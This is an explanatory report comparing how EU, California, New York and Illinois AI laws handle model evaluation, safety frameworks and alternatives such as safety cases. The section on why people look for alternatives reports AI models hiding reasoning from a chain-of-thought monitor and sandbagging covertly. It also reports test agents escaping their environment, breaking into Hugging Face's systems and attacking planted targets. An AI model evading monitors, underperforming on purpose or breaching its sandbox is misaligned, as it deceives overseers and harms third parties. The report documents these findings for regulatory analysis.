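# How regulators treat AI developers' proposed alternatives to model evaluation

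## Model evaluation, safety frameworks and the authorities involved

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most capable general-purpose AI models, the kind that run chatbots and coding agents. The laws differ in scope and strictness, but all rely on model-level evaluation and safety frameworks, which AI companies adopted before any law required them. Model-level evaluation means testing a single trained model, before or after release, for dangerous capabilities or behaviour. A safety framework is a developer's written account of how it identifies, measures and reduces severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Developers and researchers who see gaps in these practices have proposed other grounds for governments to trust an AI system.

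### One evaluation, from question to score

A common worry about advanced models is that they could help someone with little training make a biological weapon. Having people try would be unsafe, so developers test models on a related task instead. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses laboratory troubleshooting because it suspects that practical laboratory knowledge is one of the main things a novice lacks.

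OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, the report of test results released with the company's flagship model in September 2026, describes one such test, a set of 322 virology questions from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Virologists with doctorates, or working towards them, wrote and reviewed the questions. Each question describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, followed by four to ten statements. The model earns credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one.

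The threshold is based on human results. SecureBio recruited 36 virology experts, who scored 22.1% on average; an expert at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%. OpenAI rounds that up to 31% and treats it as the level of a strong expert. Astra scored 55.78%. Because OpenAI trains its models to refuse some questions about dangerous biology, a raw score can understate a model's knowledge. OpenAI therefore also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, which for Astra was 63.11%.

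A large part of evaluation is elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists the usual methods. Testers rewrite prompts and adjust settings such as the randomness of the output. They may also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples from the field under test, or bypass the safeguards that make it refuse requests. They also build scaffolding, software that gives the model tools such as internet access and lets it work through a task in many steps. They tune these methods on different tasks from the ones used to score the model, to avoid inflating the result.

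Question sets are the least resource-intensive form of evaluation. UK AISI described three tiers, ranging from automated tests that take a few days to several weeks of probing by specialists. The top tier can include uplift studies, which compare how people perform a harmless but relevant task with the model's help and with only existing tools, such as a search engine. The institute warned against making strong claims based on automated tests alone.

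OpenAI ran four tests of this kind on Astra and found the model over the threshold on three, though it said that two of them may have become too easy to be informative. On 60 questions about tacit laboratory knowledge, Astra's raw score was 63.33%, below the 80% threshold, and it passed only after an adjustment for refusals raised the score to 90%. Without that adjustment, Astra would have passed the threshold on two tests at most. OpenAI decided to treat Astra as having "High" biological capability as a precaution, and said that further laboratory studies might change that conclusion.

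### How a framework turns a score into a decision

"High" and "Critical" are two levels in OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of such frameworks by METR, a research non-profit that helped to invent them, quotes both levels. A model is High if it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys the model. A model is Critical if it creates a qualitatively new route to severe harm, one with no ready precedent, and OpenAI must then have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

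On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra's hacking ability was Critical, the higher level in its framework. A model qualifies as Critical if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and kept testing the model.

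OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the later tests. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of attacks on known vulnerabilities. Because those vulnerabilities might have been in its training data, OpenAI built a new test set from 20 recent, serious flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. While working on these, Astra found and exploited two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. On 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra had met the Critical threshold.

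Two days later OpenAI released the model, but gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced hacking abilities. A Critical rating delayed and narrowed the release but did not prevent it, because the framework lets the company release a model once it judges its safeguards sufficient. OpenAI set the threshold, chose the tests and judged the safeguards itself.

Other companies' frameworks follow the same pattern but vary considerably. METR compared the twelve that existed in December 2025. All twelve described safeguards for deployment and some form of accountability. Nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for calling off a deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Only seven committed the developer to drawing out a model's full capability in tests, a notable gap given how much depends on the results. The thresholds also differed in kind. xAI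 and Magic relied heavily on numerical benchmarks, while Microsoft used qualitative judgement to sort capabilities into levels from low to critical.

### From voluntary policies to legal duties

METR introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and the first company policy appeared that September. OpenAI published its own in December. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments that they would each write one, and four more joined later. These promises, called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, were voluntary, and a company that ignored them risked only its reputation.

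The first attempt to go much further was California's S.B. 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Lawmakers then turned to rules closer to what companies were already doing. The EU's Code of Practice, which providers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, came out in July 2025. Newsom signed a lighter California statute, SB 53, in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December. Illinois approved S.B. 315 in 2026. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's analysis of developments up to June 2026, finds four duties common to all the state bills and international schemes it compares: write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess each model's risks, and reduce those risks.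 It also observes that the American proposals that mirrored industry practice became law, while the more demanding ones did not.

The borrowing is visible in the legal texts. Signatories of the Code of Practice must define measurable tiers of risk in terms of a model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. SB 53 requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Neither text sets the thresholds. The main change is in the consequences for a company that departs from its own framework. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, explains that under SB 53 the commitments in a developer's published framework are binding, with penalties of up to one million dollars per violation. This encourages companies to keep their commitments, but presumably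 also to make fewer or weaker ones.

### Who can act, and with what power

The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models in the European Union. Developers report serious incidents to the office, which can ask them for information and for access to run its own evaluations. Signatories have had to follow the Code of Practice since August 2025, and Kodama and Chen give August 2026 as the start of enforcement.

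California divides the work between two bodies. The Office of Emergency Services receives reports of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days of discovery. Large developers also usually send it a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models. The Attorney General takes reports from whistleblowers and sues for the fines. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and creates an office for frontier developers inside the state's Department of Financial Services.

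UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), are government bodies that test models but are not regulators. UK AISI tests by agreement with the companies and cannot fine a developer or forbid a release. CAISSI, called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until 2026, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency in the Commerce Department. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads evaluations of national security risks and helps industry write voluntary standards.

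CAISSI sees things that outsiders do not. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, notes that developers frequently hand over versions with safeguards reduced or removed. But *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 commentary in Transformer, says that nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to it. An Associated Press report of November 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), found that the centre had a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent leader, and that it had stopped publishing its research.

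### Why people look for alternatives

A high score on a test for a dangerous capability is good evidence that a model has it, but a low score may mean only that the test missed it. UK AISI thought the science of evaluation was too young for evaluators to certify any system as safe, and newer results have made the difficulty more concrete.

A model that can tell a test from ordinary use may behave well only in the test. OpenAI lists this problem, called evaluation awareness, among the limits on its findings about Astra's behaviour. One of its experiments gives an idea of how much such knowledge can matter. OpenAI told Astra to break into a planted target while a second program, a monitor, read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. The monitor caught every successful attack when OpenAI did not mention it to Astra. It caught substantially fewer when OpenAI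 added a message saying that a monitor was reading the reasoning, although nobody had told Astra to hide anything. Some successful attacks at the highest effort settings contained no written reasoning. A monitor that could also see the model's actions still caught every attack. Because OpenAI told Astra about the monitoring, the experiment does not measure how often Astra recognises a test unprompted.

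Testers may also fail to draw out a capability that a model has. OpenAI calls its evaluations a lower bound, since better prompting, more training or longer runs might reveal more. A model could also hide capability by underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do this on a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told the model to avoid detection, a monitor reading its chain of thought flagged fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers. The same monitor had flagged nearly all of them for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it would probably not catch covert sandbagging reliably. It reports no case in which Astra sandbagged in a capability test without being told to. Even so, a framework that waits for a score to cross a threshold depends on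 that score reflecting the model's actual ability.

Some harm occurs before a model is released. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with software tools, using an evaluation called ExploitGym. The agents got out of the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI says difficult ExploitGym problems were central to the incident, and it is now developing tests of how agents with separate tasks find and contact one another. In a sample of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs on very similar problems, 43% contained some speculation about other agents and the chance of reaching them, compared with under 4% for Astra.

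The harm occurred during the evaluation itself. OpenAI paused certain frontier training for two weeks and held back some of its larger training runs for longer; the biggest restarted on 28 August. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its released products would have stopped the breach. If so, the gap was in how the company handled models internally. It has since built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, with two extra targets planted in the surrounding infrastructure. At maximum effort and without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked those targets in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI cautions that Astra's result on two targets is weak evidence of how it would treat other boundaries.

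The proposed alternatives fall into four types. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Developer-level regulation puts duties on the company, regardless of the model. Independent verifiers are government-recognized private bodies that assess a developer or its systems. Under safe-by-design proposals, engineers would try to rule out certain harms in how they build a system, so that safety depends less on testing the finished model.

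## What the laws require, and where they accept something else

A law on advanced AI can require a developer to test its model, to write down how it manages risk and then do what it has written, or both. A developer may want to rely on something other than testing, such as a safety case or a design that rules out certain harms. It would need an exception from a law that requires testing, but if the law requires only a written description, describing the other method may be enough. The European Union imposes both duties on developers of the most capable models, while California, New York and Illinois rely mostly on written descriptions.

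### The duty to evaluate in the AI Act

The AI Act reserves its strictest rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk, its term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. Article 55(1) gives providers of these models four duties, which Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), a law firm's chart of the Act, lists as model evaluation, assessing and mitigating systemic risks, handling serious incidents, and cybersecurity. Only the evaluation duty prescribes a method. Providers must use standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and must carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

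Article 55(2) gives a provider three ways to show that it has met these duties. It can comply with a European harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Until one exists, it can follow an approved code of practice. A provider that does neither must demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance, which the Commission assesses. The European Commission (2025) explains in its July guidelines that complying with a harmonised standard creates a presumption that the provider meets the duties that the standard covers. Following a code creates no such presumption.

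On its plain reading, Article 55(2) lets a provider comply with Article 55(1) without following the Code, but Article 55(1) still requires the provider to evaluate its model. A company that submitted only an argument from its system's design would not meet that requirement, even if the argument were good evidence of safety.

A developer could argue more narrowly that, because the Act does not define model evaluation, a mathematical proof about a model's behaviour or a close inspection of its internal workings might count as a form of it. This is harder to argue for a method that only its inventor uses, because the Act refers to standardised protocols and adversarial testing. Even if the Commission accepted the argument, the developer would still have to do some adversarial testing.

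### What the Code adds

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) turns Article 55 into detailed commitments. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues chaired the groups of independent experts who drafted its Safety and Security chapter, the only one of the three that deals with systemic risk. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the drafters call the chapter "a way of complying" with the Article 55 duties and say they assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would be subject to them.

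Signing the chapter can help a company demonstrate that it complies with the law, but under the Code's stated objectives, adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence" of compliance. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for its purpose. For companies that adhere to it, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they keep their commitments, and it may count those commitments in their favour when it sets a fine.

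The Code's evaluation duty covers more than question sets, but not every kind of evidence a company might offer would satisfy it. Signatories must run state-of-the-art evaluations suited to the model and the risk, including open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. The examples include benchmarks, attempts to break safeguards, uplift studies with human participants, simulations, and "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to show a problem so that researchers can study it. All of these involve observing how a model behaves, or how people perform with its help.

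An appendix sets quality standards for this work. Results must be accurate within the test, informative about behaviour outside it, and reproducible by others. Testers must draw out at least as much ability as the relevant attackers could, and they must use methods that minimise the risk of deception, including sandbagging. OpenAI has admitted that it would probably miss covert sandbagging by Astra, which suggests that current techniques fall well short of what this duty requires. The drafters consider at least 20 business days suitable for most risks and methods. Signatories must also bring in qualified outside evaluators. If they search early and find none, they may proceed without them but must allow for the added uncertainty when they judge the risk.

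Signatories then use the results to decide whether to proceed with a model, which they may do only if they have judged the risks acceptable, with a safety margin for errors such as tests that underestimate the model's abilities. They must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities for four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. For other systemic risks, they may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

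A signatory to the Code with a new way of showing safety could use it as additional evidence, but could not drop capability tiers for the risks that worry governments most. The Code is more flexible on security. A company can replace a listed protection against model theft with another that achieves the same objective, if it justifies the change to the AI Office. The evaluation rules have no clause allowing substitution, and the omission looks deliberate because the drafters wrote one for security.

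### Models that resemble a safe one

The Code relaxes some duties for a "similarly safe or safer" model. If a company has fully assessed a large model and then releases a smaller, weaker version, repeating the full assessment would be expensive and would probably reveal little. The company can instead compare the new model with the old one, which the Code calls the safe reference model.

The company makes a three-part comparison for each systemic risk. It must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and small gains that do not materially raise the risk. The company must also know of no difference, including in architecture or safeguards, that could foreseeably make the new model materially more dangerous. In addition, the company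 must know the reference model well. Under the Code, it is presumed to if it built the model or has all the information needed to assess it in full, including the model's parameters (the numbers that training produces).

A model that qualifies needs no outside evaluators for that risk, before or after release. If it qualifies for every systemic risk the company has identified, the company also need not update its report to the AI Office every six months or publish a summary of that report. The company must still run the benchmarks and justify the comparison in its report. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

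This exception mostly lets a company rely on an earlier evaluation of a similar model. But a model that was already on the market when the Code came out in July 2025 can serve as a reference without having gone through the Code's full assessment, provided the company knows it well and there are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. For those older models, the Code accepts a period of public use without known serious problems instead. The exception is little help to a developer with a new kind of system, because the system has to resemble a familiar model to qualify.

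### The recital on alternative means

The Code is most open to other methods in a recital, one of the introductory statements that explain its purpose. The recital covers cases where providers can show "equal or superior safety or security outcomes through alternative means that achieve greater efficiency". Signatories recognise that such innovations should count as advancing the state of the art and merit consideration for wider adoption.

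The recital requires a method to match the results of existing practice and be more efficient, so a safer method that takes more resources does not obviously qualify. A method that meets the test receives consideration, which is weaker than an exemption. The recital does not name a body to decide whether two outcomes are equal, and the evaluation commitment applies in the meantime.

To show that a design produces outcomes as safe as those of a tested model, a developer also needs a measure of safety that covers both. The obvious measure is how each system behaves under evaluation. A company could perhaps use incident records or a proof instead, but a new system has few incident records, and a proof covers only the behaviour that its authors managed to specify.

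Another recital says that appropriate measures will often need to be state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. That exception would suit a model that plainly lacks a dangerous ability. It would be harder to apply to a highly capable model whose developer argues that its design prevents misuse, because "conclusively" is a high standard and UK AISI has taken the view that evaluators cannot certify any system as safe.

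The recitals may matter more when the Code changes. Signatories that rely on an innovative method must be ready to justify it to the AI Office, so the office gets a record of what companies have tried. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the office will review the Code at least every two years and may update it as technology develops. A method that performed well alongside ordinary evaluations could be added to the Code in one of these updates.

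### xAI, Meta and compliance outside the Code

The European Commission's page on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice lists 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. It lists xAI separately because xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. xAI must therefore show by alternative adequate means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

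xAI is the clearest case of a company using the alternative route, but its choice has no bearing on model evaluation. It signed the Code's safety chapter and so accepted the Code's rules on testing. It has to justify only its technical documentation and copyright policy in its own way.

Meta went further and declined to sign the Code at all, as PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, reported when the Commission released its guidelines. More than a year later, in August 2026, the Swedish news report *EU blir världens AI-polis* from Dagens PS still gave Meta as its example of a company that refuses to sign. Meta must still evaluate any of its models that pose systemic risk, and because it has not signed, it must prove its compliance with Article 55 without the Code.

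The European Commission expects companies that have not signed the Code to report their measures to the AI Office and explain how those measures meet the Act. It suggests a gap analysis, which compares what the company does with what the Code requires. The AI Office may also make more requests to these companies for information and for access to run its own evaluations, because it knows less about how they comply.

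If a provider replaced capability tests with a safety case, its gap analysis would show no evaluations where the Code requires them, and it would have to explain why the safety case was enough. This could lead the AI Office to request the model and test it itself. The provider would do better to run some tests and present the safety case as a reason for needing fewer of them.

The guidelines are not legally binding, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page, and a gap analysis is only an example of how to explain compliance. The Code is voluntary too, but according to interface, a European technology think tank, it indicates how the Commission will probably interpret the Act. A company that doesn't commit to the Code may therefore still be judged against it.

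The Commission appears to have made no public decision accepting or refusing an alternative to model evaluation. This is unsurprising, because it could not impose fines under these rules until 2 August 2026, and providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. The AI Office sent its first formal information requests in late August 2026. In October, an Arabic-language news report by Arab48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), said the Commission was still reviewing the replies and noted that the requests do not in themselves establish a violation.

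Limited staffing may also slow the first decisions. Dagens PS reports that the AI Office has around 145 staff, an estimated 35 of whom supervise the most powerful models. Judging an unfamiliar safety argument takes more expert time than checking a company's work against a list it has signed.

If the Commission finds a breach, it can require a provider to reduce the risk or withdraw the model from the market. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine is €1.5 billion.

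### California's list of topics

California's SB 53 takes a different approach. A large frontier developer, which for this purpose means a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue that trains models above a set amount of computing power, must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten matters:

- using national standards, international standards and industry best practice;
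- setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing whether a model meets them;
- applying safeguards based on those assessments;
- reviewing the assessments and safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
- updating the framework, and deciding when a changed model needs new disclosures;
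- protecting the parameters of unreleased models from theft or tampering;
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
- making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry out these processes; and
- managing catastrophic risk from its own internal use of models, including the risk that a model evades oversight.

The law prescribes these topics and leaves the method to the developer. It sets no maximum score for a model, names no test and does not require the methods to reflect the state of the art. One developer could describe a set of virology questions with a threshold based on expert scores, and another could describe a safety case and the conditions under which it would stop relying on that case. Both would have addressed the topic of assessment, and neither would need the state's approval before releasing a model.

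The freedom has limits, because the list is written for developers that set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assess models against them. A developer has to describe how it does both. One that believed its design made such thresholds pointless would still have to address them, and "we do not use thresholds" would be a risky answer. It seems safer to define a threshold that suits the design, such as any ability to take actions without a person's approval, and describe how the company checks for it.

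SB 53 also requires a large developer to publish, before or when it releases a new model, a summary of the catastrophic risk assessments it carried out under its framework, their results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. The developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework, although the law excuses statements about compliance that were reasonable and made in good faith. The choice of method is voluntary, but the published framework is binding, so a developer must carry out whatever checks it promises there, whether monthly capability tests or something else.

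California's law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The EU Code also lists manipulation as a separate risk, but California's law does not. A developer that designed an alternative method around the Californian definition could therefore fail to meet part of the European duty.

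California lets developers replace one requirement with another only for incident reporting. The Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting rules are substantially equivalent to the state's, or stricter. If a developer declares that it will follow those federal rules, California treats it as complying with the state's incident-reporting section to the extent that it meets them. If it then fails to meet them, it breaks California law.

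California's clause names a body to decide whether a substitute is equivalent, gives it a test to apply, and requires a decision before anyone relies on the substitute. Under the EU's provision for alternative adequate means, a provider chooses its own alternative and finds out later whether the Commission agrees. But California's clause does not cover the safety framework, so it does not let developers substitute something else for assessing a model's risks. They have less need for a substitute there because they have so much freedom in choosing their method of assessment.

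### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois follow California closely. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, finds that the Illinois statute has substantially the same core requirements as the other two, including a framework that covers ten topics. A developer could therefore describe its method in much the same way in all three states.

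New York's RAISE Act differs mainly in its shorter deadline for reporting incidents and its dedicated supervisory office. Its fines also rise, from up to $1 million for a first violation to up to $3 million for later ones. None of these provisions requires a developer to use a particular evaluation.

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, goes further in checking whether developers keep their commitments. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies a yearly independent audit as the main difference from the California and New York laws. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but according to Davis Wright Tremaine, the requirement to publish a framework starts on 1 January 2028.

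According to the official summary on LegiScan's *IL SB0315* page, a developer's framework must cover risk assessment, safeguards, cybersecurity, internal governance, third-party evaluations and the internal use of models. The developer must update the framework every year. When it releases a model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* says these summaries must be machine-readable. A common format would make it easier to compare developers that use similar tests, though a safety argument in prose would fit the format less well than a set of scores.

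Only the Illinois Attorney General can enforce the Act. The law firm Greenberg Traurig lists the grounds for a penalty, which include missing reports, misleading statements, a missing audit and failure to follow the developer's own published framework. Choosing an unusual method is not among them, though a developer that commits to one in its framework can be penalized for failing to carry it out. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

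Illinois also has a clause on federal law, which appears to be broader than California's. McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight* explains that if designated federal requirements are created, a developer that meets them counts as complying with SB 315 itself. If the developer falls short of them, the Attorney General can still act under Illinois law, even if the federal government does not. A future federal law that accepted safety cases or approved private verifiers could therefore change what counts as compliance in Illinois without a new vote by the state legislature. In California, the same federal law would affect only incident reporting.

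| Law | Duty to evaluate | Room for another method | Who decides | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes, with state-of-the-art protocols and adversarial testing | Providers may prove compliance without the Code, but the duty to evaluate remains | The Commission, through the AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Yes, with detailed rules for signatories | Lighter duties for models similar to a safe one; a recital favours equally safe and more efficient methods | The signatory first, then the AI Office | No separate fine; the AI Act's fines apply |
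| California SB 53 | No prescribed test; developers must describe and follow their own method of assessment | Wide, provided the framework covers all ten topics | The developer chooses; the Attorney General can sue | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as California | Wide | The developer chooses; the state can penalise violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
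| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same as California, with a yearly audit of compliance | Wide; designated federal requirements can stand in for the Act | The developer chooses; an auditor checks compliance and the Attorney General can sue | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

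## How a framework reaches the regulator and what follows

In the European Union, a company that has signed the Code of Practice must give the AI Office the full text of its safety framework but may publish only a summary. In California, the law applies to the published framework, and no official has to read it before the company releases a model. A developer with an unfamiliar way of showing safety therefore has more chances to discuss it with regulators in the EU than in California, although neither system offers approval in advance.

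### From notification to incident reports

The European process starts when a general-purpose model is large enough for the AI Act to presume that it poses systemic risk. The Act presumes this if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of computing. Under Article 52(1), the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition, or of learning that it will. Companies plan the computing for a large training run in advance, so they often know before training ends that the model will pass the threshold.

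Suppose a new company notifies the Commission on 1 March and plans to release its model on 1 September. If it has signed the Code, it must confirm its framework within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before the release. The four-week deadline comes first, on 29 March. The company then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. The office could therefore read the company's plan for judging risk about five months before the release. A company with earlier models will already have a framework and may only need to update it.

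The framework sets out a general method, and a separate Model Report applies it to one model. In the report, the company describes its evaluations and safeguards, explains why it considers the risks acceptable, and identifies what would undermine that conclusion. The company must give the report to the AI Office by the release date. It may deliver the report up to 15 business days late if the office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company immediately supplies a shorter interim report. The Code has no waiting period in which the office could object, so a signatory can release a model before the office has read the full results.

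Signatories must reassess the framework at least every 12 months and send any new version to the office within five business days of confirming it. They must update a Model Report when they have reason to think its justification no longer holds and, for their most capable models, at least every six months. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote for both European and Californian law, lists three reasons for skipping a six-monthly update: the model's capabilities have not materially changed, OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or the model qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model.

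Serious incidents have their own deadlines, which run from when the company learns that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's parameters;
- ten days for a death; and
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

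The company must send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Both requirements come from the Code and apply to signatories. For other providers, the Act requires only that they report serious incidents "without undue delay", though the two-week deadline for notification applies to all providers.

The best time to raise an unfamiliar method is before the developer confirms its framework. The European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues, its informal talks with providers, "a first tool of choice" for assessing compliance and clarifying questions. A developer could use one to explain a safety argument or an unusual design and ask what evidence the AI Office would want. The answer would probably be more useful then than after release, because the developer could still run extra tests. But the talks produce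 no formal decision, and the office could later conclude that the method was inadequate.

A developer can also argue in its notification that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk despite its size. This helps only if the model lacks dangerous capabilities, so it does not suit a developer that accepts its model is dangerous and wants to show by other means that it has the danger under control.

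### From dialogue to binding measures

*EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a guide by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, explains that the AI Office can use formal powers when talks do not resolve its concerns. Article 91 lets the Commission request documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The fine for ignoring a request can be as high as the fine for breaking the Act's main rules.

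If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself after consulting the AI Board. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk at EU level. The Commission may appoint independent experts and demand access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Before requesting access, the office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards. A developer could use that dialogue to argue again for its alternative to testing, but only after it had already chosen to rely on it.

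Until August 2026, the Commission depended on companies to volunteer access to their models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reports that OpenAI offered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had not led to a similar offer. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once its powers began. The Commission does not appear to have announced any evaluation under Article 92 since then.

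The AI Office's small staff may be one reason for caution. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the research group Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. The office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to comply with its duties, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also ask for measures to reduce a systemic risk, but only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. If the provider offers commitments of its own during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

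This is the clearest route in the Act to a formal decision accepting a company's proposal. A developer could offer, for example, to restrict who uses a model or to install monitoring that the office had not considered. The decision would settle how the developer reduces a particular risk, but the developer would still have to evaluate its models. The developer could obtain such a decision only after the office had become concerned.

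### The taskforce and the scientific panel

The Signatory Taskforce is one of two bodies that could influence how the AI Office treats new methods. According to the European Commission, signatories set it up to help apply the Code coherently, and the AI Office chairs it. A signatory could ask the Taskforce how a part of the Code applies to a new kind of evidence, and the answer might then guide others, but the signatory may be reluctant to describe a proprietary design in front of competitors. A company that has not signed, such as Meta, would have to approach the AI Office directly.

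The scientific panel has 60 independent experts. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs it, and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Under the Act, the panel helps the AI Office develop ways to evaluate models and advises it on which models pose systemic risk. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, it can send the office a "qualified alert", which may lead to an evaluation under Article 92. If the panel needs information from a provider for its work, it can ask the Commission to request it.

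The panel has the expertise to assess an unusual technical argument, but the Act gives developers no procedure for submitting one. The AI Office would have to ask the panel for advice, or the panel would have to take up the subject on its own initiative.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office first used its Article 91 powers three weeks after they took effect. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, dates the requests to 24 August 2026 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August, but the first requests must have gone out earlier, because Borak (2026) reported them on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Mätzler notes that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". The title is confusing because companies can decline to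 answer "simple" requests about some AI systems, whereas Mondaq describes requests to providers of general-purpose models as legally binding.

Mondaq separates the requests into two sets. The first asked how companies protect their models against physical, human and AI-related threats, how they use independent evaluators and how they monitor models after release. The second asked for summaries of training data and details of copyright compliance. According to Mondaq, the second set went to more than 30 companies, which had not published the summaries or taken part in informal talks. But the Commission spokesman whom Borak cites gave the same number for requests about safety, security and training together. Far fewer companies may therefore have received detailed safety questions.

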